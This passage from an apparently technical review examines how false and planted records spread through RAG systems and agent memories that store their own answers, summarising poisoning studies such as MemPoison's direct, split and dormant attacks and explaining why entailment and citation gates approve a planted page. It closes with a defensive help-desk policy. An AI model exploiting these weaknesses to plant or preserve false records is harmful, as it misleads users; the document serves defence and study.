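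The difference in the first row is 50 percentage points, so the earlier percentages do not apply directly to a system that ranks. Ranking reduced the danger in a mostly true store and slightly increased it in a mostly false one. The question never changed and did not contain the figure, so the ranker returned the same eight records at every step in a preliminary check. The model kept reading much the same evidence, and the store moved towards whichever answer that evidence favoured.

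This is reassuring for a help desk whose pages are mostly correct only if new answers don't displace the old records. In *Spiral of Silence*, model-written text quickly rose to the top of the results, as did the stored answers in the warranty example, which pushed out two genuine pages.

Random retrieval also produced conflicting answers that a defender could look for. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the true figure in only 13–23% of single attempts. Over eight attempts, each with a fresh draw of records, they gave it at least once for 63–75% of questions. Asking again with different records can therefore reveal a conflict that isn't visible in a single answer, but asking again with the same top eight records may not.

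### Agents that store their own attempts

In agent memory, the stored records are usually attempts at earlier tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compares four storage rules on three agents, all using GPT-4o-mini. Its main tests use no planted errors. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records in the MIMIC-III dataset. AgentDriver predicts a car's path on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. The third agent identifies network attacks in the CIC-IoT dataset. Each agent starts with 100 to 180 examples and works through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks.

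The coarse rule stores an attempt if a language model judges it good. The strict rule compares the attempt with the known correct result, as a stand-in for a human reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Storage rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
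| Coarse check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new on all three tasks, though the difference on network attacks was negligible. The strict check did best on all three. The coarse check produced a large gain on hospital records and a loss on driving.

The gain on hospital records is surprising, because more than half of the attempts that passed the coarse check must have been wrong. The check stored nearly 1,800 attempts, but the agent got only about 750 tasks right. A faulty program can still contain useful parts, as in the database experiment in the previous section.

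In the driving task, the errors spread under the store-everything and coarse rules, as seen in the widening gap between agents that read their own attempts and agents that read corrected ones. Under the strict rule, the gap closed over the run, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent that read its own attempts was slightly ahead.

They also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they used the strict check to judge results, success on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the coarse check, it fell from 60.7% to 53.1% because good records were also removed. The strict results show what a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve, but a help desk has no list of correct answers to compare against.

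### Lessons that come back after deletion

Agents can also store general lessons from their attempts. Wang and colleagues, whose Anti-Persistence design the previous section described, call it "error reproduction" when a faulty lesson returns in a new form. The agent follows the lesson, makes a mistake and saves a record of what it did. It later draws the same faulty lesson from that record, even if someone has deleted the original.

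Agents using Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B went through ten rounds of learning on a household text game (ALFWorld), a simulated shop (WebShop) and science tasks (ScienceWorld). Averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, success was 53.5% for agents that stored records of their attempts, 49.0% for agents that stored lessons, and 49.3% for agents that stored both. Anti-Persistence reached 59.9%. A simple agent with no memory reached about 41%, so storing lessons still helped on average.

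A more direct test kept the method of producing lessons the same and changed only whether the agent discarded them or stored them for later tasks:

| Model and task | Discarded after use | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that storing lessons can do harm. It is much weaker evidence that errors reproduce, since a stored lesson could also hurt because it does not fit the next task. To test for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose use was associated with lower success, and checked whether new lessons derived from flagged ones were also flagged more often. They were in most of six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may use some lessons mainly on hard tasks, which would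 produce the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues claim only an association.

They also planted faulty lessons in a separate test of 30 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and computer apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with faulty ones. It therefore completed one fewer task with faulty lessons than with none. The agent could not learn from the results, so the test did not measure the effect on later rounds.

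### Planted errors in an assistant's notes

In *MemDoctor* (November 2026), Jiang, Liao and colleagues measured how often one false record leads to a wrong answer. The assistant they studied takes notes during a long conversation with text and images, merges the notes as the conversation goes on, and answers questions from them. The tests used Qwen3-VL-30B and 20 conversations from the Mem-Gallery benchmark.

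In each test, researchers altered the notes behind a question the assistant had answered correctly, let the conversation continue, and asked the question again. Because answers can also change by chance, they repeated the process with a control edit that reordered the sentences in the notes without changing any facts.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong answers, error / control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
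| Wrong value | 133 | 45% / 2% | 43 points |
| Wrong value, no other evidence for the fact | 75 | 71% / 3% | 68 points |
| Wrong value, other evidence remains | 58 | 12% / 2% | 10 points |
| Missing fact | 130 | 28% / 3% | 25 points |

When a note was altered to contain a wrong value, 97% of the wrong answers cited that note as evidence, so they would pass the help desk's grounding check. When the assistant checked its own answers without being told they were wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases.

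Without planted errors, a smaller 4B version of the assistant gave 467 wrong answers to 1,711 questions. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 of these to a stage. Of those, 28% came from writing or merging the notes, 34% from retrieval and 38% from the final answer. A false note is very harmful when nothing contradicts it, but it was not the most common cause of failure. The researchers planted one error at a time and did not save the assistant's answers in its memory, so the study covers only a single pass from record to answer.

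### When the loop cleans itself

In the experiments with single facts and with stored attempts, the loop did better when it could use information that did not depend on the store's contents. A model's own knowledge made it copy fewer false records about capital cities, true records from outside diluted the false ones, and the strict check compared each attempt with a known correct result. The majority gate took its standard from the store, so it preserved whatever answer was already winning. The Anti-Persistence agents, however, improved without outside information by discarding their lessons and working from their own records.

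The threshold gives a rough way to apply this to the help desk, which reads five records per question. If it stores every answer, a small false share tends to grow when one false record in five misleads the model more than 20% of the time. A gate raises the limit. If it passes a fraction $\ell$ of wrong answers and $s$ of correct ones, the same calculation gives

$$\gamma(1/k) > \frac{s}{\ell k}$$

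With the leniency of 41% and sensitivity of 90% from the previous section's worked example, the limit is 44%. In tests by Zou and colleagues, one PoisonedRAG passage among five succeeded 44–54% of the time, so an equally persuasive false record would tend to spread even with this gate. When TriShieldRAG's last two layers were tested, one planted passage in five succeeded only 13% of the time, below both limits. A false answer that the system wrote itself may be more or less persuasive than these planted passages.

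This calculation assumes random retrieval and a model that makes no mistakes when all the records are true. It also describes only the average tendency, and the runs by Chen and colleagues show that two stores with the same starting records can end at opposite extremes.

### How these stores differ from a document collection

The ten-record store is fairly realistic in size, because a question about the warranty draws on only a handful of records, however many pages about delivery a company also has. The repetition is less realistic. Customers might well ask about the warranty 150 times, but a help desk could store one answer instead of 150, which would leave the genuine pages in the majority.

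A help desk can also correct or delete records, which an append-only store does not allow, and it can return to manuals that its model did not write. *Spiral of Silence* comes closest to this arrangement, with human-written documents and a real search step. But its system had no gate and added five new documents per question in every round, far faster than most companies would add answers.

In the agent experiments, a wrong record such as a failed program can still be partly useful, but a stored answer that gives the wrong warranty length has no useful part. So if a storage rule raises the average success rate in an agent's memory, that is poor evidence that the same rule would help a store of facts.

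## Controlling which answers are stored, and removing bad ones later

The help desk does not have to store its answers, because it can consult the manuals and warranty terms for every question. But storing answers saves time and money on repeated questions, and a good answer may combine points from several pages. Whoever runs the system has to decide whether storing answers is worth the risk, which checks an answer must pass before the system keeps it, how to label it, and how to remove it if it proves wrong.

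### Whether to store answers at all

A cache can give the help desk much of the benefit with less risk, because the model never reads the stored replies. Staff can also turn frequent questions into new support pages, which they check like any other page.

Full write-back goes further, and Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, makes the case for it. Models often write answers that are more informative than the original passages, and an ordinary RAG system throws them away. Chinthala's system, released in December 2025, puts an answer into the collection if it passes three checks:

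- **Entailment.** An NLI model estimates how likely it is that each sentence of the answer follows from the retrieved passages. The average must be at least 0.65.
- **Attribution.** The answer's citations must point to passages that the system actually retrieved.
- **Novelty.** The answer's similarity to every document already in the collection must be at most 0.90, which keeps out near-copies.

The test used Llama 3.2 3B and was run three times on 500 questions from each of four datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Stack Overflow). Citation F1 combines the precision and recall of the answers' citations.

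| Set-up | Coverage | Documents added | Citation F1 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 20.3% | 0 | 58.3% | 31.9 |
| Write-back without checks | 70.5% | 500 | 16.8% | 54.1 |
| Bidirectional RAG | 40.6% | 140 | 33.0% | 71.0 |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search returned text close in meaning, so it does not show whether the answers were correct. A stored answer usually repeats the wording of its question, which raises coverage even if the answer is false. Chinthala reports neither the accuracy of the answers nor how many of the 140 added documents were wrong.

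There are further reasons to be cautious about these results. Standard RAG had zero coverage on three of the four datasets, so the gate must at first have checked answers there against only loosely related passages. Unchecked write-back added 500 documents, although only 400 questions per dataset were for training. The system may have stored answers to the 100 test questions too, so some of those questions may then have matched their own earlier answers. Chinthala also lists long-term drift as untested, and 500 questions are too few to reveal it.

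These results show that a gate can slow the growth of a collection, but not that write-back makes answers more accurate. A help desk with good manuals therefore has little reason to go beyond a cache.

### Why a grounding check accepts a false claim

For an answer with $n$ sentences, let $p_{ij}$ be the NLI model's probability that sentence $i$ follows from passage $j$. Chinthala's entailment score is

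$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\, p_{ij}$$

Suppose the help desk tells a customer that a fourth-year repair is free because the warranty lasts five years. The planted page states that length, so the sentence scores close to 1. Because the score is the maximum across passages, one supporting passage is enough, and a passage that contradicts the sentence does not lower it. The citation check passes too, because the system did retrieve the planted page. Both checks test whether the answer follows from the evidence, so they accept an answer that follows from a planted page.

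Averaging the sentence scores is a second weakness. If an answer has two well-supported sentences that score 0.98 and an invented one that scores 0.01, the average is 0.657 and the whole answer passes. A gate for facts should check each claim separately.

The novelty check would stop the system from storing the same sentence 150 times, as happened in the single-fact experiment in the previous section. But it wouldn't stop the first copy, or a second one worded for a different question.

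Chinthala's system also keeps notes on why it rejected answers and adds them to later prompts, which creates another route for feedback. If the gate wrongly rejects the correct answer "two years", a note could steer the model away from it next time.

A stricter gate would check for contradictions as well as support. On the fourth-year question, the other four retrieved pages are about bookings and registration, so none of them contradicts the planted page. The gate would have to run a new search about the claim itself, with a query such as "How long is the warranty?"

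### Which checks add something new

Self-grading is a weak check, since the models in the leniency tests passed 31–54% of their own wrong answers. Asadolahi and colleagues found that having a stronger model grade the answers helped little.

Asadolahi and colleagues explain why in terms of the agent's and the checker's errors. Let $U$ be 1 if a stored answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, $r$ the grade the agent gave it, and $V$ the score from a second checker. The agent's bias is $b = r - U$ and the checker's error is $\nu = V - U$. A useful checker's scores correlate strongly with $U$, and its errors correlate weakly with the agent's bias. They call this the Error-Independence Assumption.

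Suppose the system moves each grade a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the checker's score. The remaining bias is $b' = (1-\alpha)b + \alpha\nu$. The checker's error has a part that copies the agent's bias and a part unrelated to it, so $\nu = \beta b + \eta$, and the variance of the remaining bias is

$$\mathrm{Var}(b') = \big(1 - \alpha(1-\beta)\big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$$

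If $\beta$ is 1 or more, no choice of $\alpha$ improves the grades. Otherwise, the best choice removes

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b)^2}{(1-\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

If both variances are 1, a checker that copies none of the agent's bias removes half of the variance, and one that copies half of the bias ($\beta = 0.5$) removes a fifth. A checker that partly shares the agent's bias can therefore still help a little. Asadolahi and colleagues call independence a necessary condition, but the proof rules out only checkers with $\beta \ge 1$.

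They then compared checkers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded. The correlation between the grades and the truth started at 0.22, and the last column shows how much each checker changed it.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with the agent's bias | Correlation with the truth | Change in the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked repeatedly | −0.03 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
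| Same model, told to look for faults | 0.36 | 0.22 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT-5.4 models | 0.33 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Best possible weighting of the three | 0.30 | 0.42 | – |
| Checker that retrieves evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | +0.59 |

The panel did not help because its members made similar mistakes. The errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even a weighting fitted to the correct answers reached only 0.42. Asking one model repeatedly produced errors that were independent of the bias, but the model had too little knowledge. *ConsistencyGate* relied on a similar test of repeatability, which may be why it let so much through.

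The checker that retrieved evidence did far better. The agent had marked 144 of its answers as correct, but only 15 were. With this checker, the system stopped treating 123 of the 144 as correct and kept all 15 that were. Removing 123 at random would have lost about 13 of the correct answers.

#### A gain on a database task

In a full test on the BIRD database task, Asadolahi and colleagues' correction method, LUCID, used a different signal, which needed no retrieval or extra model calls. It flagged a stored query if running it failed or gave varying results, if it returned nothing, or if it contained a name that was not in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from another record. The agent could still read flagged queries, but no longer as trusted examples.

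Accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%, with a gain of 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other. The signal missed many wrong queries, but 90% of the queries it flagged were wrong, compared with 46% of all stored queries.

If withdrawing a wrong record gains $g$ on average and withdrawing a good one loses $h$, flagging helps when the share of flagged records that are wrong exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{h}{g + h}$$

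If withdrawing a good record does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, withdrawing flagged records is worthwhile only when more than half of them are wrong. The help desk can tolerate many more false alarms, because if it withdraws a good stored answer, it can answer again from the manual. If that does a ninth as much harm as leaving a wrong answer in place, withdrawing flagged answers is worthwhile when more than a tenth of them are wrong. Retrieval-time filters can tolerate fewer false alarms, because they may discard the only document that contains a fact.

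A warranty answer doesn't contain a query that can be run to check it, but the maker probably has a product database that lists each appliance's warranty in months. Comparing the answer with that field takes little work, and the check's errors come from a different source than the model's.

#### When the checker reads the same planted page

Asadolahi and colleagues did not test a checker whose own sources were poisoned, but their reasoning implies that it would fail. They expect errors to be independent when the checker reads evidence unrelated to what produced the answer. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages helped to produce the answer, so a checker that searches the same collection may find the same planted page and approve "five years" for the same reason. Its error then matches the agent's bias, a case that no correction can improve.

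Write-back makes this worse, because the checker can also retrieve earlier wrong answers and count them as support. The checker must therefore search only documents that neither the public nor the system can change.

### Checks on agent memory

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checks protect the memory of AI agents, using 1,227 cases, ten models and three ways of organising memory. In a direct attack, one stored record is harmful by itself. In a split attack, several records look harmless separately but mislead the agent together. In a dormant attack, a record has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up. The table shows how often the agent later behaved as the attacker intended.

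| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Lower weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Filter for unusual new records | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| A language model judges each record before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check cut direct attacks by about 90%, but split and dormant ones by only 56% and 64%. A check that reads one record at a time cannot detect effects that appear only when the record is combined with others or used in a later context. The combined defence, which also acts at retrieval, did better on all three types of attack. The agents' accuracy without an attack hardly changed, at 93.8% compared with 94.4%.

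Ordinary mistakes can combine in the same way. Suppose the help desk stores one answer saying that extended cover applies to machines bought online, and another saying that extended cover lasts five years. Each might be true of some product and pass the gate, but together they could lead the system to tell a customer with a different product the wrong warranty terms. The system therefore has to check the final claim when it answers, even if every record it used passed an earlier check.

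Gao and colleagues also removed the planted records from what the agent retrieved, and between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct. So removal works well if someone knows which records to remove.

### What the checks cost when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four memory defences on ordinary conversations. The tests covered 255 questions about five long conversations from the LoCoMo dataset, with three runs. Two defences never fired. One looked for typical phrases of prompt injection, and the other blocked text from outside sources, which LoCoMo does not label. The other two were an anomaly detector, which read each turn before storage, and a reranker, which judged each memory after retrieval. Both used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same model as the agent.

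| Defence | What it removed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% |
| All four together | The same 9 turns, and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, although the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. An earlier version of the study attributed a loss of 4.4 points to the reranker, but Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from comparing two different models.

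The change in accuracy did not reflect all of the reranker's mistakes. The reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a hand check of 50 such removals, only two were justified. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A likely reason for the mistaken removals is that the reranker saw a short note without the question or the conversation it came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, but has not tested this. A help desk that wants to check its stored answers later should therefore keep the source text with them.

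Like most of the filters, these defences are simple versions of published ideas, and stronger ones might take longer to run. Chinthala's gate more than doubled the time per question, from 32 to 71 seconds, although part of the increase came from write-back itself.

### Separate stores and lasting provenance

A system can limit the damage from a weak gate by keeping original documents and its own answers in separate stores. The gate then searches only the originals, so a stored answer never counts as support for a claim. If everything goes into one index, each record needs a label to show whether it is a document or an answer, and labels easily get lost.

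*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how untrusted text gets into an agent's memory. Web pages, tool results, user messages and old memories all enter the same prompt, and the model cannot reliably identify the source of each statement. When the agent condenses its history into a note, its instructions usually do not require it to keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Once the agent decides to write a note, most systems save it without a check. In tests of two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks got the attacker's content into memory.

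A summary can also make a claim look more certain than it was. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, cite tests in which an agent recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. They argue that each record's provenance must be traceable to the original text through every summary and merge. A simple rule for the help desk is to trust a record no more than the least trusted text it depends on. If a summary draws on the warranty terms and a customer's email, the system trusts it only as much as the email.

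This rule could also exclude genuine repair tips on an open wiki. The survey describes one study with the same problem, in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that puts these records beneath the search. Staff approve a version of each document, and the model can read only approved versions. A chain of cryptographic fingerprints shows whether anyone has altered a document's history, and a log records which version each answer used. The fingerprints prove that the text is unchanged since approval, but not that it is true.

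The lead author works for a company, PromptOwl. The evidence so far is modest. In a test with 30 questions and outdated documents in the collection, ContextNest passed 97% and an ordinary keyword search passed 90–93%, a difference of one or two questions. A second test gives a stronger reason to keep a log. Sulpovar and colleagues used embedding search to run 50 queries repeatedly over 1,060 documents, and 80% of the queries did not always return the same results. Running a search again may therefore not show which passages led to an old answer.

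Controlling who can write to the store matters as much as recording who did. In their survey, Lin and colleagues call for an authenticated source and an authorisation check for every write, and note that a label supplied by the writer is not enough. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide published by France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) on 17 November 2026, covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as the risks in how a system accesses, selects and uses outside sources. ANSSI notes that attackers have already used some of the published attacks.

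### Expiry

Expiry limits how long an undetected error can do harm. Suppose the help desk stores 100 answers a day and 1% are false. Without expiry, it has 365 false records after a year. If every answer expires after 90 days, it never has more than about 90. The false share of stored answers stays at 1%, because correct answers expire too. But the genuine documents do not expire, so stored answers are less able to crowd them out of the search results.

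A stored answer should expire a set time after the system stores it, and using the answer should not extend that time. Otherwise, a wrong answer to a common question would last the longest. Lin and colleagues warn in their survey that keeping records because they are popular or recent can preserve harmful ones and discard good ones. A stored answer should also expire as soon as one of its source pages changes, even if the answer is new.

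### A defence with a very small memory

Most retrieval-time defences store nothing between questions. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, is an exception. For each question it stores only its previous answer and two numbers, which measure how strongly the evidence supported and contradicted that answer. This takes about 1 kilobyte.

Like ReliabilityRAG, RADAR uses an NLI model to compare the answers from separate passages, but it scores support as well as contradiction. It then labels each passage $i$ as kept ($y_i = 1$) or dropped ($y_i = 0$) so as to minimise

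$$E(y) = \sum_i \big[y_i F_i + (1 - y_i) S_i\big] + \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

$S_i$ is the penalty for dropping a passage, which is high if the passage ranks well and agrees with the others. $F_i$ is the penalty for keeping it, which is high if well-supported passages contradict it. $M_{ij}$ is the penalty for keeping only one of two passages that agree. A standard algorithm, min-cut, finds the exact minimum of the total penalty.

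The previous answer takes part as if it were another passage. RADAR calculates its belief in that answer from the earlier support $\pi$ and the average support $L$ in the new passages:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

Suppose the previous answer was "two years", with earlier support of 0.8. If the new passages also support it at 0.8, the belief rises to 0.94. If the maker has extended the warranty to three years and support falls to 0.05, the belief drops to 0.17. RADAR recalculates $\pi$ from the latest passages after each answer, so an old answer does not become harder to replace over time.

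Chen and colleagues tested RADAR with DeepSeek on 500 questions whose correct answers change over time, retrieving 50 web pages at each step. With a poisoned page in first place, RADAR answered 63.6% of questions correctly and the attack succeeded on 17.5%. The figures were 53.9% and 27.5% for ReliabilityRAG, which also received all the earlier pages, and 25.7% and 53.2% for an undefended system.

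They also gave some older defences their previous answer to the same question in place of the old pages. This is the closest published test of those defences with reuse, although the answer went into the prompt and never into the collection. Without an attack, reusing the answer lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 59.9% for RobustRAG and from 73.5% to 64.2% for Astute RAG, but raised it from 73.4% to 83.1% for InstructRAG, above RADAR's 74.0%.

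RADAR's memory is safer than write-back mainly because it is limited to one question. A wrong answer about the length of the warranty can influence the next answer to that question, but it cannot serve as evidence about repairs or extra cover. This limit also prevents the memory from helping the system answer other questions.

### Undoing a bad write

When a false record gets in, the simplest repair is to restore an earlier copy of the store. This discards every good answer stored since then, and it can bring back text that staff have deleted. If the help desk deletes the planted page on Wednesday and restores Monday's copy on Friday, the page returns. The survey by Lin and colleagues therefore defines a correct rollback as the old state with all current deletions and access rules applied.

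A more precise repair removes only the false record and whatever the system derived from it. The survey describes an experiment with agents that learn skills from earlier skills. Removing only the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing the skills learned from them recovered more, but not all of it.

How much a deletion removes depends on how the system wrote its records. LinEra, another system in the survey, treats everything the model could see while writing a record as a source of that record. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when each memory summarised a whole session, and 3.8% when each covered four turns. The F1 score on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session memories and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn memories. A help desk should therefore store one answer per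 record and avoid long summaries of many conversations.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

The help desk needs to know where to start deleting, and often it has only a complaint to go on. According to the survey, RAGForensics showed that investigators can trace an attack in a fixed collection back to its source. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAGForensics looks for texts whose meaning directly overlaps with the wrong answer, and that it fails when an attacker disguises the link.

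Their own method, RAGOrigin, starts from the question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and cuts the list into groups of $k$ texts.
2. It has the model answer from one group at a time, starting at the top, and stops once enough groups no longer produce the reported answer.
3. It scores each text in the groups it has examined on three things: its similarity to the question in the retriever's vectors, how well its content matches the question, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.
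4. It averages the scores and uses clustering to separate the suspicious texts from the rest, so nobody has to set a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts, and against 15 attacks, three of them designed to evade it. They report that it identified the poisoned texts accurately throughout, including when the collection changed or some user reports were unreliable.

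Two problems remain for a system that stores its answers. A stored answer of "five years" also ranks high and pushes the model towards the false figure, so RAGOrigin might flag it alongside the planted page or instead of it. Staff would be right to remove the stored answer, but they would still need its provenance to trace the figure to its source. The method also depends on someone reporting the error, and a customer who is told that the warranty lasts five years has no reason to complain until the maker refuses a repair.

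### A policy for the warranty help desk

The help desk could combine these measures as follows:

1. **Divide the text into three stores.** The first contains warranty terms, manuals and price lists, and only named staff can publish there. The second contains wiki pages and other outside text. The third contains the system's own answers. Statements about warranties must come from the first store, and if it has no answer, the question goes to a person.
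2. **Use stored answers only as a cache.** The system can return one to a customer who asks the same question about the same product. It never retrieves one as evidence.
3. **Check each claim before storing an answer.** The gate runs a new search in the first store for every claim. At least one current document must support it, and none may contradict it. A warranty length must also match the product database. Staff read the first few answers on each subject, because early corrections did the most good in the single-fact experiment.
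4. **Log the sources.** Each record includes the permanent identifier and version of every passage in the prompt, with a mark on those that the answer cites.
5. **Let answers expire.** An answer lasts 90 days, or until one of its sources changes.
6. **Keep daily copies and a deletion list.** The system applies the list whenever staff restore a copy.
7. **Ask test questions every week.** Staff choose questions with known answers, including oddly worded ones such as the fourth-year repair, so that errors come to light without a complaint.

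Suppose the help desk adopts this policy after a period of unrestricted write-back, during which it did log its sources. A customer complains, and staff find the planted page, $P$. They block it, add it to the deletion list and then search the log for everything that depends on it:

$$W_0 = \{P\}, \qquad W_{n+1} = W_n \cup \{y : \mathrm{sources}(y) \cap W_n \neq \emptyset\}$$

The first pass finds every stored answer whose prompt contained the planted page. The next pass finds every stored answer whose prompt contained one of those answers, and the search continues until a pass finds nothing new. The system then suspends all of them at once and answers each question again from the first store.

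| Stored answer | What was in the prompt | Result of answering again |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth-year repair is free | The planted page and four unrelated pages | Replace: the customer pays |
| Year three needs no extra cover | The planted page and four unrelated pages | Replace: the warranty ends after two years |
| The warranty lasts five years | Two genuine pages, the planted page and the two answers above | Replace: two years |
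| How to book a repair | The booking page, the planted page and three others | Restore unchanged |
| Delivery takes three days | Five delivery pages | Not suspended |

The booking answer was never wrong. A search limited to cited passages would not have flagged it, but could also have missed an answer that was influenced by the planted page and didn't cite it. If too many answers are suspended, the help desk only has to make a few extra model calls.

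Blocking the page does not by itself correct the first two answers. The original searches for those questions found no genuine page that gave the length of the warranty, and repeating them might not find one either. The system has to search separately for the warranty length, which both answers depend on.

The log may also have gaps, so staff should search the cache, conversation summaries and open chats for "five years" and similar wording, and contact customers who received the wrong figure. They should then ask the test questions again, and repeat them whenever they restore a copy.

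The same procedure also works when there has been no attack. When the maker changes the warranty from two years to three, publishing the new terms suspends every stored answer that depended on the old ones.
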